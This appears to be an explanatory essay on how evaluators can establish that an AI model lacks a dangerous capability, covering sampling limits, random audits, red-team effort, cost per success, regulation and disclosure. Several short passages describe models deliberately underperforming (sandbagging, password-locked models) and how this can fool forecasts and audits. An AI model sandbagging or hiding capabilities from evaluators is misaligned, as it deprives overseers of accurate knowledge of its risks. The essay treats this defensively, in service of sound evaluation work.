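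One objection is that a benchmark only has to predict real-world outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. Jo and Wilson accept that outcomes are the final test but think a stated theory helps show what a score can predict. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) supports them on one point, arguing that more abstract conclusions rest on stronger assumptions, which need more evidence. The theory matters less when an evaluator can check predictions against actual outcomes, but for a rare and dangerous skill there may be few outcomes to check.

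### A skill that stands alone

An evaluator who predicted a solve rate of zero for all 2,000 invented capabilities would be exactly right about 1,800 of them and off by 20 percentage points on the other 200. The average error would be only 2 percentage points, so the average error can be low even when the evaluator misses every capability the model has.

Results on some capabilities can predict results on others only when the capabilities are correlated, so they don't predict an isolated skill. In the example of 100 groups, suppose the model has one dangerous capability but lacks the other 19 in its group. An evaluator who tests one random capability per group would miss the dangerous one about 95% of the time, because the one chosen is usually among the other 19. Testing every capability five times would miss it 33% of the time.

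Language models have uneven abilities. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. A single ability scale would have predicted the opposite. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* compared 15 models on 18 abilities and found that newer models were generally better, but not on every ability. Similarly, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

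Dangerous skills may be less closely tied to a model's other abilities than most skills are. If a developer has removed material about pathogens from the training data, the model will probably know less about them than its other abilities suggest, and a forecast based on those abilities will err towards a false alarm. A model trained specifically to find flaws in one kind of software may be much better at this than its other scores suggest, so anyone relying on the forecast will miss the skill.

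A forecast is still useful when the evaluator tests the capability. A result far below the forecast may point to a faulty task, a refusal or a model that is failing on purpose. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators can reasonably use forecasts to find suspicious failures and choose the order of testing, but not to replace the tests.

### When a few tests can guarantee a result for many tasks

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when a limited number of tests can guarantee a conclusion about a whole family of tasks, including tasks the evaluator never tested. They assume the evaluator sees only the scores of the model's answers and can't retrain the model or look inside it.

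They first consider average performance in *m* different *environments*. Each environment is a known mix of test questions, such as the questions that nurses or programmers ask. The evaluator wants all *m* averages to be accurate to within ε, with a joint probability of at least 1 − η. If the environments have no questions in common and nothing else connects them, results in one give no information about another, and the number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to *m*/ε². Finding out how badly the model does in its worst environment takes just as many tests.

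If the environments overlap, a single sample of questions can serve all of them. The evaluator draws questions from a shared mix and corrects the weight of each answer separately for every environment, as in importance sampling. The number of tests is then roughly proportional to

(1 + *V*) × ln(*m*/η) / ε².

*V* measures how poorly the best shared mix fits the environment it fits worst. If *q*(*z*) is the share of question *z* in the shared mix and *p*(*z*) its share in one environment, the mismatch for that environment is

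Σ *q*(*z*) × (*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) − 1)².

Suppose there are 2,000 environments, and each draws on a different half of the same pool of questions, using every question in its half equally often. *V* is at most 1, and a shared sample needs about a thousandth as many tests as separate samples. If no two environments share a question, *V* is 1,999 and a shared sample needs no fewer tests than separate samples.

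This guarantee holds for any model, but the evaluator must know the mix of questions in every environment. The proof that no sampling method of this kind can do much better also requires, roughly, that no environment relies on extremely rare questions much more than the shared mix does. The result is useful for measuring how one capability varies among many groups of users. It helps little with unrelated capabilities, such as virology and programming, because their tasks have hardly any questions in common.

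The second part of the analysis concerns rules that a model should follow on every input, such as adding any two numbers correctly. The numbers from zero to about a million form 1.1 trillion pairs. If a model adds every pair correctly except for one block of 27 million, and the evaluator doesn't know where the block is, ten thousand tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting it. If they miss it, the results are identical to those of a perfect model.

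Wu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. If *T* tests and an error allowance of *M* failures satisfy

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ (number of possible inputs)/4,

then no testing method can promise to estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M* with a probability of two thirds. This holds even for simple programs, provided that they are large enough to recognise a block of inputs and that the number of possible inputs is large. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved one.

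The same mathematics applies if successes and failures are swapped. A model could fail on all but a small block of inputs, much like a password-locked model, and the evaluator would be unlikely to find that block by testing alone.

A guarantee is possible if the evaluator knows enough about what kinds of faults can occur. For example, suppose a model checks whether a fixed selection of bits contains an odd number of ones, and its only possible fault is using the wrong selection. With that fault, it would answer exactly half of all inputs incorrectly, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. There is no such assurance for language models. The theorem rules out a general guarantee about every input, but it covers the worst case, and a real model's failures need not fall on the untested inputs. Random sampling can still give a good estimate of an average or a total.

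### Retesting a random sample of the absences

An evaluator can use a *random audit* to estimate how many capabilities a low-effort first test missed. The evaluator retests a random sample of the capabilities reported as absent in depth, finds the share that the first test missed, and assumes the same share holds for all reported absences. This requires no theory of how abilities relate to one another.

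On the invented list, leaving lucky successes aside, five runs per capability produce 134 reported capabilities and 1,866 reported absences, of which about 66 are misses. A deep retest of 200 absences would find about 7. The estimate for the whole list is then

(7/200) × 1,866 ≈ 65 misses,

with a 95% range of roughly 26 to 132. The table shows typical results for audits of different sizes.

| Absences retested | Misses found | Estimated total | 95% range |
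|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 9–256 |
| 100 | 4 | 75 | 21–185 |
| 200 | 7 | 65 | 26–132 |
| 400 | 14 | 65 | 36–108 |

At 38 runs per capability, the audit of 200 takes 7,600 runs, while retesting every absence would take about 71,000. Even if the audit found no misses, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that there were no more than about 28 in total.

The retest should again require about four successes per capability. If one success were enough and 1% of runs succeeded by luck, the sample would produce about 61 false discoveries alongside the 7 real ones.

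An audit estimates how many capabilities were missed, but it identifies only the ones in its sample. After finding 7, the evaluator should expect about 58 more among the capabilities recorded as absent that were not sampled. Any particular missed capability has only an 11% chance of being in the sample. It is therefore better to retest every dangerous capability in depth and draw the random sample from the others. With 20 dangerous capabilities and 38 runs for each, this would add at most 760 runs.

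The method for checking a ranking can also check predictions. If an evaluator predicts that 1,000 untested capabilities are absent, and deep tests of a random 100 find none present, as many as 30 of the 1,000 could still be present.

An audit can only find misses that the deeper test would catch. If the retest adds runs but keeps the same scaffold, tasks and prompts, it finds only the misses caused by bad luck. With 5% of the setups broken, as in the earlier example, such an audit would put the total at about 62 misses when there are really 72, however many runs it used per capability.

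The retest should therefore use rechecked tasks and a different setup, such as another scaffold or further training on an example. If a model deliberately fails at a skill in both tests, the audit will count the skill as truly absent.

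## When is there enough evidence to say that a model lacks a capability?

No number of failed runs can show that a model would fail under every possible setup. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. An evaluator can defend a narrower claim that names the people who might misuse the model, their resources and the period the claim covers. For example, evidence can support or undermine the claim that a criminal group with $10,000 could not get the model to complete a particular attack within six months, while "This model cannot attack a network" is too broad to test.

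Evaluators could report a capability as absent once they have matched the effort of a plausible misuser, or once further effort stops improving results. They could also declare that they know of no easy improvement, or show that a success would cost more than a misuser can pay.

### Matching the people who might misuse the model

In the Redwood Research post, Clymer describes a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, as a stand-in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team is more capable than those people, its failure is evidence that they would fail too. His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone-wolf terrorists and each be more skilled.

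The comparison is less reassuring when the team has a long list of capabilities to test. In four weeks, 100 contractors can work a total of 2,000 days, or one day for each capability on the hypothetical list. A terrorist needs only one of those capabilities and can spend months on it. If the team tests only the 20 dangerous capabilities, it can spend 100 days on each.

The result also goes out of date. Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods. He suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict access after a worrying result, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

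The evaluator also has to know how skilled the test's users should be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often leaving unclear whether a danger threshold refers to a novice or an expert using the model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But one way to reach "High" for hacking is to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the threshold doesn't specify who is operating the model, so a test with novices could miss what an expert would achieve.

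### Continuing until the gains stop

An evaluator could instead keep improving the setup until the score stops rising, which requires no assumptions about attackers. But if a model fails every run, its score stays at zero and appears to have levelled off from the start. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, a full attack needed at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have seen no gain from raising the budget from 1 million to 20 million tokens, and might have stopped there.

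Partial credit makes this mistake less likely. Shah and colleagues recommend tests that show gradual improvement, for example by counting milestones. If a larger budget gets the model further through the attack, the evaluator has a reason to continue even though every run still fails.

METR's stopping rule for the practice tasks lets evaluators finish before gains have stopped completely, even if new kinds of failure are still appearing. This saves effort, but evaluators don't learn how much performance would have improved with more work.

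A plateau also doesn't show what a model can do with budgets larger than those tested. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that a test at a fixed budget cannot describe a model that its developer later offers with a larger one. The proposed remedy is for developers to declare the largest reasoning budget available for one call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would prevent developers from testing a model with a smaller budget per call than they offer, but it wouldn't limit a misuser's total effort, since an agent can make hundreds of calls during a single task.

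### Declaring that no easy improvement is known

METR asks evaluators to declare two things when they finish. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning they don't expect another team to do much better on the test set. The second is that their *safety margin*, the allowance they add to the measured capability for what further elicitation might reveal, is large enough.

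A team could honestly make the first declaration after trying very little, so METR recommends then checking it by having a second team try to improve the model's performance significantly. Evaluators can also compare their forecast with what agents based on the model later achieve. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that the evaluators had an acceptable reason for leaving each failure unfixed.

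The second team's check may come after the model's release, too late to prevent harm from a missed capability, but it can still show how far to trust the same evaluators next time. If the list of capabilities is long, the second team could check a random sample, as in the random audit. However, if it uses the same published methods as the first team, it may overlook the same improvements.

Developers also need evidence that their safety margin is large enough. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous, measures 37.9%, and adds 20 points to allow for better elicitation, for a total of 57.9%. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, removing the cost limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%, a gain of 24.7 points, which exceeds that margin.

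*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin because later scaffolds could make a model more dangerous. It also predicts that this kind of argument will become less useful as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, which would leave no margin to demonstrate.

If every run fails, the evaluator can add a safety margin by making the task easier than the real one, for example by completing the first stages of an attack or giving the model a password that a misuser wouldn't have. If the model still fails, this is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than the same number of failures without help.

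### Putting a price on a success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting how much a misuser could expect to spend before succeeding. If an attempt costs *c* on average and the solve rate is *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

expected cost per success = *c*/*p*.

In one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, so the expected cost per success was about $224. In another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many attackers could afford $224, so a solve rate of 1.7% is not necessarily harmless.

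These figures are averages, so an attacker who spends $224 on the encryption challenge has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Spending about $670 raises this to 95%.

Expected cost is a useful measure when attackers can retry or attack many targets, and lose little when they fail. It is a poor measure for a state-backed group attacking one closely watched system, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders, close off the route and have political consequences. For an attacker with only one chance, the 1.7% solve rate matters more than the expected cost of $224.

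If every run fails, the evaluator can only give a lower limit. After *k* failures, for large *k*, the upper bound on the solve rate is about 3/*k*. If the evaluator spent *S* = *kc* in total, then with 95% confidence

expected cost per success ≥ about *S*/3.

An evaluator therefore has to spend about $30,000 on failed runs to rule out an average below $10,000. That would come to $600,000 for the 20 dangerous capabilities on the invented list and $60 million for all 2,000.

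Even this result would not show that an attacker with $10,000 will fail. If the expected cost of a success is exactly $10,000, such an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many failed runs as the attacker can afford (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58), which would cost about $580,000 for a single capability. A better setup or an easier version of the task may provide more evidence for the money than repetition alone.

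All these figures hold only if the attacker's setup is no better than the evaluator's. Irregular recommends adding a buffer because attackers may have better agents. Prices also change. A success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars.

When every run fails, Irregular treats the result as a likely limit of the model's capability, but insists that evaluators state how much they spent. This matters because the difference between no successes and one can be luck. If a model solves a task in 1.7% of runs, there is an 18% chance that a hundred runs will all fail.

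### What rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Code is voluntary, developers may comply with the Act in other ways, and enforcement of the Act's rules for these models begins on 2 August 2026.

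Developers who sign the Code agree to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They also agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario, and to test models with the kinds of tools and scaffolds they expect customers to use.

The Code also covers the resources that evaluators need:

- enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
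- enough staff, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores
- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods.

These requirements address several reasons evaluations miss capabilities, but they set no minimum number of runs or budget. The Code is more precise about the outside attackers a developer's security must withstand. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. Ten people working for four months would put in about 800 working days, compared with 100 for five evaluators working for 20 days. A similar description of each misuser would make the requirement to match misusers much easier to check.

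Signatories to the Code don't have to arrange external evaluations for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The new model's scores on a set of quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error, and the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have gone through a full risk assessment. This requirement prevents a long chain of comparisons in which each model is slightly more capable than the last.

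Company frameworks vary much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them in late 2025. One criterion was how well a company justified its claim that its elicitation was comprehensive, including whether it matched that of realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. Seven companies scored 10% or less for explaining how later fine-tuning or scaffolding affects their assessments. All 12 scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

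These scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. The promises can still have legal consequences, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. It combines tests that are practical for frequent releases with periodic deeper investigations to check them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the capability, and OpenAI has to judge how much more a misuser might find. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of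 the framework in August 2026.

The AISI protocol is a checklist for elicitation experiments. It covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers also report experiments that brought no improvement, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. These reports also help others judge a negative result by showing what researchers have already tried.

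### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a *system card* or similar document describing how they tested a new model. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what eight companies had disclosed about their elicitation.

| Model | Attempts per task | Other details disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 in a virology test | Flexible token limits and scaffolds for hacking tests; versions without refusals for weapons tests |
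| GPT-5 | 12 in hacking tests | Tools for hacking tests; further training, scaffolds and prompting, without saying which tests used them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 in hacking tests | Scaffolds and tools; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours in AI research tests |
| Llama 4, Grok-4, R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If a model failed all five of its attempts at a task, its true solve rate could still be as high as roughly 45%. That limit falls to 22% after 12 failed attempts and 6% after 50. It can't be calculated for the five models in the last row. The comparison also omits staff time, so readers can't tell whether anyone spent an hour or a month improving the setup.

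Developers rarely disclosed costs, but Irregular names two exceptions. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of an attempt on one hacking benchmark, and an update to the GPT-5.2 card gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. All these documents describe models from 2025, and cards for newer models may disclose more or less.

### How demanding the standard should be

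The main argument for a demanding standard is that misusers have advantages over evaluators. An evaluator may have a few weeks before release, while misusers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can use methods published in the meantime. They can also focus on one capability.

The argument against spending more effort on elicitation is that the time and resources required grow quickly without bringing certainty. Even 20 business days is a long time for a developer that releases a new version every month or two. Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is right, but they consider exceeding the likely misuser's effort a poor use of resources that could go to other safety work. For example, an engineer who spends a month trying to elicit an ability the model lacks can't spend that month improving the monitoring of users.

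Careful elicitation can also create risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. Withholding them would make it harder for outsiders to check a negative result.

The standard of evidence can reasonably depend on how much harm a missed capability would do, as Irregular proposes for spending on evaluations. For most of the 2,000 capabilities on the hypothetical list, the evaluator need only report that they did not find the capability with a stated amount of effort. For the 20 dangerous ones, the evaluator should at least match the effort of a specified misuser and have a second team check the result.

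A developer can also assume that a dangerous capability is present and add safeguards without waiting for proof. SC Media reports that OpenAI decided to treat all its future models as though they could reach the "High" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra may reach the higher "Critical" level as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. Acting on preliminary evidence avoids the work of establishing certainty, but restricts some models unnecessarily. Safeguards also offer little protection for models with published weights, so evidence that the capability is absent matters most for those models.

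### What to report for each negative result

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know what the evaluator tried. METR asks for explanations of failed runs, and Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent on running the model and on helping it, for example with tools or human assistance. Under the Code, ways to show that results are sound include large enough samples, repeated tests under different conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts.

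The table combines these requirements in an invented record for one capability.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A novice with $1,000 could not use the model to break into a small office network within six months |
| Basis | Direct test, not a prediction from other results |
| Model and setup | Version without refusals; command-line scaffold; three prompts tried; no fine-tuning |
| Effort | 38 runs of up to 2 million tokens each; $304; six days of staff time |
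| Result | No successes; solve rate below 7.6% and expected cost per success above $105, with 95% confidence |
| Checks | A person completed the task in the same environment; staff read all 38 transcripts; one training example brought no sign of sandbagging |
| Cause of failure | The model lost track of which machines it controlled; the team knows of no easy fix |
| Safety margin | The model also failed ten runs in which it started with a valid password |
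| Next test | In six months, or sooner if a much better scaffold appears |

A report on thousands of capabilities can describe the shared setup once and then list only what differs for each capability. Details that would help someone misuse the model can go to a regulator or an outside reviewer instead of the public.

The 38 failures do not support the claim in the first row. At $8 per run, a novice with $1,000 could make 125 attempts, and at least one would almost certainly succeed if the solve rate were 7.6%. The failures are much stronger evidence about someone who gets a single attempt with the same setup, whose chance of success would be at most 7.6%.
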